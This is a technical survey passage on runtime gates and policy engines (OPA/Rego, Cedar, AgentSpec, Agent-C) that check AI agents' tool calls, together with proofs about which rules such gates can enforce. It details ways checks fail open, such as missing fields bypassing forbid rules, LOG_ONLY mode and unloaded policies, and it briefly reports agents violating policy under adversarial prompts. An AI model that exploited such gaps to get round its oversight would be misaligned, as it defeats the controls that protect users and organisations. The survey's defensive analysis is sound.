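Ray proves that letting a gate substitute actions, as well as allow or block them, does not enlarge the class of rules it can enforce, where enforcing a rule means being both sound and transparent. A transparent gate can substitute only when the proposals break the rule, and at that point a block would also prevent the violation. An engineer could therefore convert a gate that enforces a rule by substitution into one that enforces the same rule by blocking, by running the original gate and blocking whenever it would substitute.

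The other result is that substitution limits the loss from a judge's false alarms. Suppose the judge for P1 wrongly flags 10% of harmless emails, and each blocked email counts as a loss of 1. The expected loss per harmless email is then 0.10. If the gate instead sends the email without the flagged sentence, and this counts as a loss of at most 0.3, the expected loss is at most 0.03. In general, substitution reduces the expected loss from *f* to at most ℓ*f*, where *f* is the false-alarm rate and ℓ, between 0 and 1, is the largest loss from a replacement.

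This holds only if the replacement is permitted after every permitted history. "Pay 500 dollars" fails the condition, because the assistant might already have paid the electrician 300 that day. "Pay whatever remains under the cap" always satisfies P2 but breaks P3 after a revocation. A gate can meet the condition by checking the replacement against all the rules and blocking the call if the replacement breaks any of them.

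The benefit is also limited to compliant proposals that the gate would have blocked by mistake. Code tests P2 exactly and makes no such mistakes, so the result gives no reason to prefer a 500-dollar payment to a block. A replacement can even be worse than a block. If the judge flags "The guest in room 12 can't have nuts" and the gate deletes that sentence, the remaining email could be more dangerous than no email.

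### Rules with a prepared response

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule specifies a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. One rule is triggered by a money transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is outside the user's family. The software intercepts the agent's loop before an action runs, after its result arrives and when the agent finishes.

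AgentSpec offers four responses when a rule applies. It can stop the agent, ask the user, tell the model that it broke a rule so that it plans another action, or run an action that the rule's author chose in advance. The last option replaces the original action without measuring how similar the two actions are. The language's formal definition doesn't require the replacement to comply with the other rules, so the rule's author has to make sure that it does.

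Wang and colleagues tested the language on three types of agent:

- For an agent that writes and runs code, they used 25 categories of risky instructions. The agent tried to run code 422 times and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. The researchers, acting as the user, inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless. Two categories account for 58 of the 89 unflagged attempts, and there the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw.
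- For a simulated household robot, the rules reduced completion of hazardous tasks to zero in all ten categories. Without them it had been as high as 79%, for tasks that involved breaking or dropping things. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
- For a self-driving system, every run complied with traffic law in eight scenarios where the car had previously broken it or failed to finish its journey.

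The clearest use of prepared substitutions was in the driving tests. For example, when another vehicle is within 10 metres, one rule sets the following distance to 10 metres and the overtaking distance to 20. For both settings, a larger distance is obviously safer. In the published examples for the code agent and the robot, the rules instead call for asking the user or stopping. The researchers wrote the code agent's rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so these results provide little evidence about hazards that a rule's author has not anticipated.

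### Drawing another call from the model

Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, makes the model produce the replacement. A developer writes rules about the order of calls and the state of the tools, such as "before reading an order, look up the customer, and check that the order belongs to them". Agent-C translates these rules into logic. When the model generates a call, an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, checks whether adding that call to the history would break a rule.

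If a call would violate the policy, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. With models whose weights are public, Agent-C can erase the text back to the start of the tool's name and sample again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation. Commercial services don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C resubmits the whole prompt to them instead. If no compliant call appears within a fixed number of attempts, Agent-C gives the model an error message on its next turn.

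In one test case, a customer asks to return a camera and the agent tries to open the order without identifying her. Agent-C rejects that call, and the agent looks her up first. A search over edited arguments could not have found this repair, because the repair uses a different tool. In the PayPal case, the agent declines the refund and passes the customer to a human.

Kamath and colleagues evaluated Agent-C on retail and airline customer-service tasks. "Utility" in the table is the share of tasks the agent completed while following the policy.

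| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without | Utility with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The 100% figures follow from the design, because the solver rejects any call that breaks the coded rules. The utility figures are more informative, but part of the gain may come from the scoring, which gives an unguarded agent no credit for a task it completes by breaking a rule. In a comparison run by Agent-C's developers, utility on the retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, was 25.5% without a guard, 37.4% with AgentSpec and 53.3% with Agent-C.

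### Silent rewriting or open refusal

A gate that rewrites a call without telling the agent lets the task continue without further output from the model or an interruption to the user. In continuous control this is often the only workable choice. A drone, for example, needs a new command many times a second and may crash without one. An email or a payment can usually wait for the agent to try again.

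Silent rewriting also makes the agent's record false. Suppose the gate changes the electrician's payment from 900 dollars to 500 and the payment tool returns "success". The agent's prompt then contains a request to pay 900 and a result confirming it. The agent may email the electrician that the invoice is paid in full, and it has no reason to send the remaining 400 tomorrow. The gate's history is correct, so P2 still holds, but the agent plans its later steps from the wrong balance.

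Nobody chose the 500-dollar payment. The user asked for the invoice to be paid, the agent proposed 900 dollars, and the rule's author only set a limit. Any approval the user gave for the original call may not cover the new one. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to the exact arguments and to the details shown to the user, so a changed amount would need a new confirmation.

Refusing a call and explaining why avoids both problems but requires another model output. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent receives an explanation and either declines the task or proposes a revised call, which the gate checks again. *RAIL Guard* (2026) provides some evidence that this need not reduce how many tasks agents complete. Agents finished 70.2% of tasks with no guard, 70.8% with a check before each action, and 71.3% when they could also revise a rejected plan.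 However, the rate of unsafe tool execution without a guard was only 10.6%, so there was little for the check to change in most tasks.

The gate can also suggest a permitted call when it refuses one, such as a payment of the 500 dollars left under today's cap. If the agent then proposes 500 dollars, its record matches what happened, and it can tell the electrician when to expect the rest. Silent rewriting is easier to defend when it doesn't change what the call means, such as when the gate adds a credential to a web request. If the gate changes an amount, a recipient or the content of a message, it should at least return the call that actually ran along with its result.

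## Policy engines: Open Policy Agent and Cedar

A policy engine determines whether the rules permit a tool call, so that a gate can refuse or replace a call that breaks them. Two open-source engines, Open Policy Agent (OPA) and Cedar, now check tool calls in commercial agent products. Programmers first used both to control what people and programs may do in ordinary software.

### Rules kept apart from the application

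*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the older approach with an imaginary to-do list application. The function that opens a list has four nested conditions that refuse access unless the user is an administrator or the list's owner, reader or editor. A programmer can easily drop a "not" or nest the conditions wrongly. An auditor who wants to know who can open a list has to read the program, and adding a new kind of user means changing code in several places.

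Policy-as-code puts the rules in separate files, in a language designed for writing policies. A single line in the application calls the engine for a decision. An organisation can then review each change to the rules, keep every earlier version, and test the rules separately from the application. A compliance team can tighten a payment rule without rewriting the agent that makes the payments.

The engine evaluates a structured request with named fields such as the tool, the recipient and the amount. AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals*, the guide to a package that connects OPA to agents, suggests as a rough test that a rule suits a policy engine if its author can point to a field and write an exact check on it. P2 and P3, the email and payment assistant's rules on daily totals and revoked access, pass this test if the request includes a record of earlier events, but P1, the rule on personal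 data, fails it.

### One payment through OPA

Suppose the assistant's user adds a simpler rule to the daily cap: no single payment may exceed 500 dollars. The assistant proposes paying an electrician's 900-dollar invoice. The enforcement point holds the call and describes it in JSON, a text format for labelled data:

```json
{
  "tool": { "name": "pay" },
  "args": { "recipient": "electrician", "amount": 900 },
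  "runtimeContext": { "role": "assistant" }
}
```

This follows the default layout in the AI SDK package, which also includes the conversation so far. OPA can combine the input with stored data, such as a table of roles or the approved list from P1. The organisation loads this data separately and can update it without changing the rules. The single-payment rule needs no stored data because the limit is in the rule.

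OPA's rule language is called Rego. A natural first attempt at the policy looks like this:

```rego
package payments

deny if input.args.amount > 500

allow if not deny
```

A Rego rule gives its name a value if everything after `if` holds. Otherwise the name stays undefined, which is not the same as false. For the 900-dollar invoice, the comparison holds, so `deny` is true. `not deny` therefore fails, and `allow` stays undefined. For a 300-dollar payment, `deny` is undefined and `allow` is true.

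OPA returns the result to the enforcement point but does not control the payment tool, so the rule has no effect if the enforcement point logs the result and pays anyway. The enforcement point must also interpret a missing result. OPA returns no value for `allow` for the 900-dollar payment, and an enforcement point that treats a missing value as permission would pay the invoice.

### A payment with no amount

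The model might omit the `amount` field from a request, in which case the payment tool might pay the full invoice by default, or the tool might use a field named `total` instead. Either way, the comparison with 500 has no result, so `deny` is undefined. Rego's `not` succeeds when the expression after it is false or undefined, so `allow` is true.

| Request | `deny` | `allow` |
| --- | --- | --- |
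| Amount of 300 | undefined | true |
| Amount of 900 | true | undefined |
| No amount | undefined | true |

The policy therefore allows a payment of unknown size. Adding the line `default allow := false` is common advice, but it doesn't fix this problem on its own. A default applies only when no rule gives the name a value, and here the second rule makes `allow` true. The author also has to replace that rule with one that lists what must hold before a payment can go ahead:

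```rego
package payments

default allow := false

allow if {
    is_number(input.args.amount)
    input.args.amount > 0
    input.args.amount <= 500
}
```

All three conditions must hold. If the amount is missing, the first condition has no result, so the rule doesn't apply and the default makes `allow` false. The 900-dollar payment now also produces an explicit false instead of a missing value.

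The second condition rejects negative amounts and `null`, JSON's empty value. Rego ranks `null` below every number, so it would otherwise count as "at most 500". The first condition makes the requirement explicit, so that a later editor who removes the second to allow refunds doesn't let `null` through.

Stored data can go missing too. If the organisation kept the limit in a data file that failed to load, the first policy would allow payments of any size (failing open), while the repaired one would refuse them all (failing closed). Users will soon complain if legitimate payments are refused, but failing open can go unnoticed for months because every payment succeeds.

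### Cedar's permits and forbids

Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar. Each Cedar policy is either a `permit` or a `forbid`. It names a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource, and it can add conditions on their attributes or on a record called the context. In agent products, the context holds the tool's arguments. Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` applies and no `forbid` does. The order of the policies doesn't matter.

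In simplified form, a Cedar version of the first attempt at the payment limit is:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 };
```

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that reading a missing field raises an error in Cedar, and that Cedar ignores any policy that raises one. Ignoring a permit policy can only make the system stricter, but ignoring a forbid policy can make it more lenient. For example, suppose a permit policy applies to a payment and a forbid policy checks its amount. If the amount is missing, Cedar ignores the forbid policy and allows the payment.

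One Cloud Please, a blog about cloud services, gives an example of a similar mistake. A forbid policy was meant to block connections to an administrative endpoint unless a context field showed that the request came from the administrators' network. For requests from elsewhere, the application omitted the field instead of setting it to false. Cedar therefore skipped the forbid policy and allowed the connection.

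Cedar's `has` operator tests whether a field exists, so the author can repair the payment rule by forbidding everything except a payment with a known, acceptable amount:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless {
    context.input has amount &&
    context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

The author could also put the same two conditions in the permit, and a payment without an amount would then match no permit. However, the limit would apply only to that permit. If a colleague later added a broader permit for the finance team, the team's agents could pay 900 dollars. The forbid prevents this because it overrides every permit.

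Cedar's response also lists the policies that raised errors. As a precaution, an enforcement point can refuse any request that led to an error, even if Cedar's decision was to allow it.

### Checking Cedar rules before they run

Cedar has a validator to catch such errors before deployment. An application supplies a schema that lists its actions, the fields each request contains, their types, and which ones are optional. The validator rejects a policy that reads an optional field without first checking that it is present. It also catches misspelled field names and warns about policies that can never apply.

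The faulty forbid would fail validation if the schema marked `amount` as optional. If `amount` were required, the forbid would pass, but it would be safe only if every request contained an amount. Cutler and colleagues describe validated policies as "(mostly) error-free", and validation is optional in Cedar itself.

A valid policy can still allow or deny the wrong requests. To compare two sets of policies, Cedar translates each into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, which Agent-C also uses to check agents' calls against rules about order. The solver looks for a combination of a request and stored facts that one set allows and the other denies. If someone changes `<= 500` to `< 500` while tidying the payment rule, the solver can return a payment of exactly 500 dollars as a counterexample. If it proves that no counterexample exists, the two sets agree on every possible request,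 which no finite number of tests could establish.

In Cutler and colleagues' example applications, translating and solving such a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. They designed the translation so that the solver always reaches an answer, finds every real difference and reports no false ones. These guarantees require a more limited language. Cedar has no general loops and, according to AWS's *Limitations*, also lacks regular expressions (a common notation for text patterns) and floating-point numbers.

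Comparing policies can't show whether either one matches what the organisation wants. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states that refunds are limited to "$500 or less", but its rule requires an amount `< 500` and so denies a refund of exactly $500. A solver would expose this mistake only if somebody had also written the correct version in Cedar. This mistake blocks a legitimate refund, but a similar one in a `forbid` rule could allow a payment that the organisation meant to stop.

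### What Cedar's proofs cover

Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a compact model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of the model, including these:

- If any forbid applies, Cedar denies the request.
- If no permit applies, Cedar denies the request.
- Changing the order of the policies doesn't change the decision.
- Evaluation always finishes.
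- A policy that passes validation never causes a type error.

The last property applies only to requests that match the schema. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that could have kept it running forever.

The Lean model has about 1,700 lines, while the production code, written in Rust, has about 15,700. No proof shows that the two always agree, so the developers generate millions of random test cases a day and compare their answers. For components without a Lean model, such as the parser, they test expected properties directly. These two kinds of testing found 21 more bugs.

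The proofs also didn't cover every component at the same time. Disselkoen and colleagues were still writing a Lean model of the translation into logic, whereas Cutler and colleagues list a verified version among their contributions. The evidence that Cedar evaluates rules as written is much stronger than the evidence for most software's correctness, but it doesn't show that an organisation wrote the right rules.

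Cutler and colleagues also compared Cedar's speed with that of Rego and OpenFGA, a language for permissions based on relationships, such as "editors of this folder". On randomly generated inputs for three example applications, Cedar was 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego. Cutler and colleagues developed Cedar and chose the applications, so an independent test would be more persuasive.

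The difference in speed rarely matters for agents. In Disselkoen and colleagues' random tests, the production version of Cedar took a median of 10 microseconds to reach a decision. An engine 80 times slower would still take less than a millisecond, while a language model often takes seconds to propose the call.

### Checking an action without finding a replacement

A policy engine tests whether a proposed action is in the policy-feasible set, whereas projection searches that set for the member closest to the proposed action. Neither OPA nor Cedar does this search, and neither has a built-in measure of distance between tool calls. When Cedar denies the 900-dollar payment, it identifies the forbid policy responsible but doesn't propose paying 500 dollars instead.

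The solver that compares Cedar policies does search through possible requests, but it runs while people are writing the rules. It looks for any request on which two policy sets disagree, regardless of how much that request differs from one an agent has proposed.

OPA can return more than yes or no because a Rego rule can construct any JSON value. In the AI SDK package, a rule can return a decision to allow, deny or ask a human, together with a reason. The package passes the reason for a denial to the model and the reason for an approval request to the human reviewer. A separate rule can return a list of permitted tools, and the package hides the others from the model.

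A Rego author could use this flexibility to suggest a smaller payment:

```rego
suggested_amount := 500 if input.args.amount > 500
```

The gate could then refuse the 900-dollar payment and tell the agent that it can pay at most 500 dollars at once. For a single limit, this gives the same answer as projection, but the policy author worked out the replacement in advance and OPA only returned it. A fixed suggestion can also violate P2 if the assistant has already paid the electrician that day.

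### The same verdict every time

Vendors describe policy engines as deterministic, meaning that the same request, rules and data always produce the same decision. This makes tests repeatable and lets an auditor reproduce a refusal months later, if the organisation has kept the inputs.

Determinism doesn't make the outcome safe. A policy that allows everything is deterministic, and so is the first Rego policy, which allows every payment without an amount. Even if the engine evaluates the rules perfectly, several other things have to be right:

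- The rules have to express what the organisation wants. A single-payment limit, for example, doesn't cap the day's total.
- The request has to describe the call in the terms that the rule assumes. If the payment tool uses pounds, a payment of 500 pounds passes a check meant for 500 dollars.
- The stored data has to be current. If the approved list still includes a former accountant, the engine will make the same mistake on every email to that person.
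- The enforcement point has to carry out the verdict, and the tool has to do what the request describes.

### What three products do by default

AWS, Microsoft and the AI SDK project all offer policy checks for agents. Their defaults differ most when something is missing:

| Product | No policies loaded | No rule matches the call | Error during evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentCore Policy | Denies | Denies | Cedar ignores the faulty rule |
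| Agent Governance Toolkit | Allows | Denies in strict mode | Denies |
| AI SDK package | Allows with the optional setup | Allows unless the policy sets another default | Denies |

#### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that runs outside the agent's code. A gateway intercepts tool calls, and an engine checks each one against Cedar policies. Administrators can write these policies directly or have the service generate them from plain English.

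AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises "deterministic enforcement with strong guarantees", regardless of how the agent works. The defaults support this claim. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, an engine with no policies denies everything, so omitting a permit policy blocks legitimate calls instead of exposing a tool. The service also builds a schema from the tools' descriptions and rejects any policy that names a nonexistent tool. But the guarantees cover only calls that pass through the gateway.

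An administrator can weaken the guarantee further by connecting an engine to the gateway in `LOG_ONLY` mode, in which the engine records its verdicts but the gateway blocks nothing. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, this overrides the settings of individual policies, so even an active forbid policy has no effect. The mode is useful for testing rules on real traffic, but an organisation that forgets to switch it off will record violations without preventing them.

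Administrators can also disable the analysis that checks for overly permissive, overly restrictive or ineffective policies. AWS's *Policy create and update* notes that schema checks still run. These catch errors such as wrong field names, but they don't catch a limit entered with an extra zero.

Policy changes take a few seconds to apply. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an emergency rule that forbids every tool call, but an agent could still make payments before the rule takes effect.

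The word "deterministic" also needs a qualification. Since June 2026, policies in AgentCore have been able to use results from Guardrails, a service that looks for problems such as planted instructions or sensitive data (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). One published rule forbids a call when the confidence score for violent content exceeds 0.7. The comparison with 0.7 is exact, but the score comes from a judge and can be wrong. AWS sensibly recommends collecting scores from days or weeks of real traffic before choosing a threshold, but a threshold chosen this way is hard to reconcile with a strong guarantee.

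AWS has also extended Cedar with a language called Dogwood, whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier actions. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), a policy set that refers to earlier actions loses Cedar's automated analysis, including the ability to compare policies with a solver.

#### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

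Microsoft (2026) released this toolkit as an open-source preview in April 2026. It checks each tool call against rules written in Rego, Cedar or YAML, a common format for configuration files, and works with more than 20 agent frameworks.

To show why such checks are needed, Microsoft reports an internal test with 45 adversarial and 15 legitimate prompts. By its account, agents with safety instructions in the prompt but no external enforcement violated the policy in 26.67% of adversarial scenarios, which would be 12 of the 45. The figure measures how well instructions work alone, so it doesn't show how many of those violations the toolkit would have stopped.

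Microsoft openly documents the toolkit's limits, and some of what it acknowledges conflicts with its introduction to the toolkit. The introduction says that the audit logs record the outcome of each tool call, but *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* says that they record attempts and verdicts without verifying whether an action succeeded. If the payment service accepts a request but never sends the money, the log can still show an allowed and executed payment.

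The introduction also claims full coverage of a risk category called "Context Injection & Over-Sharing". Yet the list of limitations describes an agent that uses a permitted search tool to find a confidential personnel document and then summarises it in a permitted chat message. The toolkit checks the two actions separately and doesn't detect the leak. The claim of full coverage is therefore too strong, even if the toolkit evaluates each call deterministically.

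If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any policies, the toolkit allows every action while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". Strict mode prevents this by denying any action that isn't explicitly permitted.

Agent identifiers begin with `did:mesh` in the Python version and `did:agentmesh` in the TypeScript version. A company that forbids payments by `did:mesh` agents would therefore not restrict its TypeScript agents, because the rule doesn't match their prefix.

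Microsoft's published evaluation time of less than 0.1 milliseconds applies only to the policy engine. When agents on different machines exchange messages, the toolkit must also verify identities and use the network. Microsoft expects the total delay to be 5 to 50 milliseconds per interaction, which is still short compared with most model responses.

#### The AI SDK package

AI SDK is a TypeScript toolkit for building AI applications. Its OPA package checks each tool call against a Rego policy before the call runs. The policy can run inside the application or on a separate OPA server. In both cases the enforcement point is part of the agent's own program, which Kaptein and colleagues call self-regulation.

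The package denies a call if OPA returns an error or the server is unavailable, which supports the guide's claim that errors fail closed. But if OPA works normally and no rule matches, the package treats the policy as not applicable and allows the call. The guide documents this behavior and recommends a default denial for anyone who wants to block unmatched calls.

That default works with the guide's decision style, where a rule must match before it allows anything. It would not fix a policy that allows every call without a recognised violation, because that policy itself returns "allow" when the amount is missing.

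The package also has an optional setup function that allows every call if no policy file is configured. This is convenient on a developer's own computer but dangerous if a production server starts without the file. The standard setup can instead make the application fail at startup. For tools discovered while the agent is running, the package offers a wrapper that by default sends any call without a matching rule to a human.

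The guide recommends introducing a new policy in shadow mode, where the package reports each verdict but approves every call until the developer turns enforcement on. It warns that a first version usually denies some calls that its author meant to allow. Developers can also write policy tests and run them with OPA's own test program before every release, without starting the agent. For the payment limit, useful tests would include an amount of exactly 500 dollars, a `null` amount, and a missing amount.

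The package gives OPA the conversation so far, which lets a rule add up earlier payments or deny a second deletion. But P2 limits the total for the whole day, and a total based on one conversation misses payments the assistant made in others.

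## Rules about sequences of actions, and which of them can be enforced

An assistant that is allowed to read a customer database and email outsiders can leak the database through two permitted actions, and a gate that checks each call separately can miss the leak. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the violations organisations worry about most, such as leaks and breached information barriers, are properties of sequences rather than single actions.

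### A policy as a function of the path

Kaptein and colleagues define an agent's path as the list of its completed steps, each with a type, an input and an output. A policy *j* is then a function

π_*j*(*A*, *P*, *a*, Σ) → [0, 1]

with four inputs:

- *A* is the agent, with registered details such as its purpose, owner and risk class.
- *P* is its path so far.
- *a* is the proposed action, which has a type and an input but no output yet.
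- Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents, for instance of which agents have read which data.

The result is the probability that committing *a* would break rule *j*. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic. Six of their eight example policies are:

| Policy | Inputs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time restriction | *A* | 1 outside the agent's permitted hours |
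| Personal-data check | *P*, *a* | 1 if the action accesses personal data and the path contains no earlier check for such data |
| Approval | *A*, *P*, *a* | 1 if a high-risk agent acts externally and the path contains no human approval |
| Data exfiltration | *P*, *a*, Σ | For external messages, the highest sensitivity level read so far divided by the maximum level |
| Information barrier | *A*, *P*, *a*, Σ | 1 if the agent has data from one side of a barrier and the action involves the other side |
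| Execution bounds | *P* | Rises with the number of steps and reaches 1 at a set maximum |

A rule that looks at the path can still be imprecise. As written, the approval rule accepts any earlier approval, so a person who approves one email also permits every later email on the same path. And if the gate checks the time restriction only when a task starts, as Kaptein and colleagues suggest, a task that begins five minutes before closing time can run all night.

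The policy engine combines the policy results π_*j* into the violation score 1 − ∏(1 − π_*j*). Suppose an agent has read a document at sensitivity level 3 of 4, has used a fifth of its allowed steps, and now proposes an external email. The two graded policies return 0.75 and 0.2, so the score is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. The engine compares this score with thresholds to decide whether to allow the email, pause for human review or block it.

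The 0.8 is hard to interpret. An agent that has used a fifth of its steps does not have a 20% chance of breaking the step limit, and 3 divided by 4 is not the probability of a leak. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the scores against real violations, so the product they describe, from the company Kyvvu, treats them as indicators of severity. Low scores also accumulate. Ten policies that each return 0.07 give a combined score of 0.52, which might block an action that no single policy would block.

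They also propose a risk budget for a fleet of agents, which limits the expected sum of the scores at each task's final step. But an agent could email restricted data and then finish by saving an internal note. The exfiltration policy returns 0 for the note, so the leak would not count toward the budget.

Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments and describe their contribution as conceptual. They expect most useful policies to return only 0 or 1, which avoids the calibration problem. The theory below concerns such rules.

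### Storing a few values instead of the history

Paths can run to thousands of steps, so rereading the whole path before every action would be slow. Kaptein and colleagues instead keep a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. The gate updates these values after each step.

This loses nothing if any two histories with the same stored values lead to the same verdicts from then on. The single bit that records a revocation for P3 meets this condition, since earlier emails and payments don't affect the verdict. Kaptein and colleagues state that stored values are enough for all eight of their examples and for most policies that matter in practice.

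P2, the daily payment cap, requires a running total for each recipient and day, so no fixed number of counters is enough. Ray therefore sets no limit on the number of counters, although at any moment the gate stores only the ones it has used.

Designers have to choose which values the gate stores before they know every future rule. If a company later restricts agents that have visited a certain website, a gate that didn't record those visits can't apply the new rule to tasks already under way without going back to the full log.

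### Safety properties

Even a gate with unlimited memory of the agent's actions couldn't enforce every rule, because some violations never become certain at any particular action.

Formally, a policy is the set of infinite sequences of actions that comply with it. A finite history is *permitted* if at least one continuation of it complies. A policy is a safety property if every sequence that breaks it has a finite beginning that is not permitted. P2 is a safety property because once the assistant has paid the plumber $300 and then $250 on the same day, no later action can repair the violation.

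In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied execution monitors, which watch a running program and stop it before a forbidden step. According to Ray's summary, such monitors enforce only safety properties. A monitor decides using only the steps taken so far, so if every finite sequence of steps could still be continued in a way that satisfies the policy, stopping the program is never justified.

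Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) considered a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can hold back an action and insert it into the sequence later. This lets it enforce some policies that are not safety properties, but only if actions can be delayed. A gate in front of an email or payment tool decides on each proposed action when it arrives, and it can't retract an action that has taken effect.

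### Ray's theorem

Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise every permitted history. The theorem assumes that at least one sequence complies with the policy and that the gate receives correct answers to any question it can't answer itself, such as whether an email contains personal data.

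Suppose first that a policy meets both conditions. Before each action, the gate checks whether the history would still be permitted with that action added. It allows the action if so, and otherwise blocks it and leaves the history unchanged. The committed history is therefore permitted at every step. For a safety property, a sequence whose every beginning is permitted complies with the policy, so the gate is sound. It is also transparent, because every beginning of a compliant sequence is permitted and the gate therefore allows every action in the sequence.

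Conversely, a gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a policy that is not a safety property. Then some infinite sequence *x* violates the policy, although every finite prefix of *x* could still be extended into a compliant sequence. Now suppose the agent proposes *x* one action at a time.

When the agent proposes the tenth action of *x*, the first ten actions of *x* are also the beginning of some compliant sequence. Transparency requires the gate to allow the tenth action of that compliant sequence. The gate has the same history and proposal in both cases, so it must allow the action in *x* too. The same argument applies at every step, so the gate commits all of *x*. This breaks the policy, which means the gate is not sound.

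We still have to show that the gate has enough memory. The gate is transparent, so it lets every permitted history through, because each has a compliant continuation. It is also sound, so it stops any other history at or before the action that rules out compliance. We can therefore already use the gate to recognise permitted histories, by checking whether it alters any action in a given finite history.

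Ray extends the argument to gates that make random choices, which also can't enforce any policy outside the safety properties. The theorem assumes that blocking an action has no outside effect, which is reasonable for an unsent email but not for a moving vehicle.

A binary policy in Kaptein and colleagues' form always describes a safety property, because a result of 1 means that a particular action violates the policy. Such a policy can therefore express "no external email without an earlier approval", but not "every email eventually gets a reply".

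### A payment that needs a confirmation

Ray illustrates the limit with the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If the agent has paid but not yet confirmed, it could still confirm at any later point. The rule is therefore not a safety property, because no finite history is enough to prove a violation.

An edit automaton can enforce it by holding the payment until the agent proposes the confirmation. A gate in front of an irreversible payment has to decide earlier:

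| Agent's proposals | Edit automaton | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay, then confirm | Holds the payment, then releases both | Must allow the payment in order to be transparent |
| Pay, then nothing further | Never releases the payment | Has already allowed the payment, so the rule is broken |

The two cases are identical at the moment of payment, so the gate can't treat them differently. Blocking all payments would be sound, but it would also stop an agent that was about to confirm. Substituting another action doesn't help, because it would also alter compliant sequences.

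Holding the payment back isn't always practical. If the agent needs a receipt number from the payment to write the confirmation, the two actions block each other.

Engineers can often change the rule instead. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it with one stored bit if each confirmation covers one payment. "After a payment, do nothing else until you have confirmed it" is also a safety property. The second rule doesn't guarantee a confirmation, since the agent may stop, but it prevents the agent from doing other work first.

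If a rule sets a deadline, such as requiring the agent to confirm within 24 hours, anyone can recognise a violation when the time runs out. A gate still can't prevent the violation, because it can block actions but can't stop time from passing. Ray's theorem covers sequences of the agent's own actions, and he cites earlier work by Basin and colleagues (2013) that separates the events a monitor can control from those it can only observe.

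The same test sorts the assistant's three rules:

| Rule | When a violation becomes certain | Can a gate enforce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P1: no personal data to unapproved recipients | When the email goes out | Only with an exact test for personal data |
| P2: daily cap for each recipient | At the payment that exceeds the cap | Yes, with a counter for each recipient and day |
| P3: nothing after revocation | At the first email or payment afterwards | Yes, with one bit |
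| Eventual confirmation | Never | No |
| Confirmation within 24 hours | When the time runs out | No, but software can detect the violation |

P3 depends on when the revocation reaches the gate. If the user revokes access at noon and the revocation reaches the gate a minute later, an email sent in between complies with P3 according to the gate's record, even though the user had already revoked access.

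### Duties

Organisations also have rules that require actions. For example, an agent that installs software on a company machine may have to notify the head of security afterwards. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a prototype whose rules can express such duties. Its rules can be permissions, prohibitions, obligations, or dispensations, which waive an obligation in particular circumstances.

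In the most detailed example, a payments agent may make a high-value payment only with a credential from the treasury office. If the payment exceeds a legal reporting threshold, the agent must also file a report with the US authorities within 15 days. A dispensation removes this duty when the other party is legally exempt.

AgenticRei checks each tool call with an engine outside the model. If the engine permits the call, the software runs it and appends the text of any obligation to the tool's result. It also registers a deadline and alerts somebody if the agent misses it.

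Joshi and colleagues state that only the issuing of an obligation is deterministic. Fulfilling it is up to the agent, and AgenticRei monitors this through deadlines and audits. The model receives the obligation as text in its prompt and can fail to follow it, as with any other instruction. Joshi and colleagues describe the installation as permitted only if the agent accepts the duty to notify, but in their design the agent first receives that duty along with the result, after the software is installed.

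No rule language could close this gap for a gate, because "every installation is eventually followed by a notification" has the same form as the payment rule, so Ray's theorem applies to it too. A gate can, however, refuse the next installation until the agent has sent the notification for the previous one. Joshi and colleagues regard this kind of check for an earlier event as a workaround, needed in Rego and Cedar because those languages have no obligations, but it is the part of the duty that a gate can enforce.

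For a simple notification, the safest choice is to leave the model out. Ordinary software can notify the head of security whenever it runs an installation, which makes the notification as reliable as that software. Joshi and colleagues say they are working to automate obligations where possible, and they propose signed receipts as proof that an agent has fulfilled one. So far they report that decisions take less than 10 milliseconds, but not how often agents fulfilled their obligations.

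### Tracking what an action depends on

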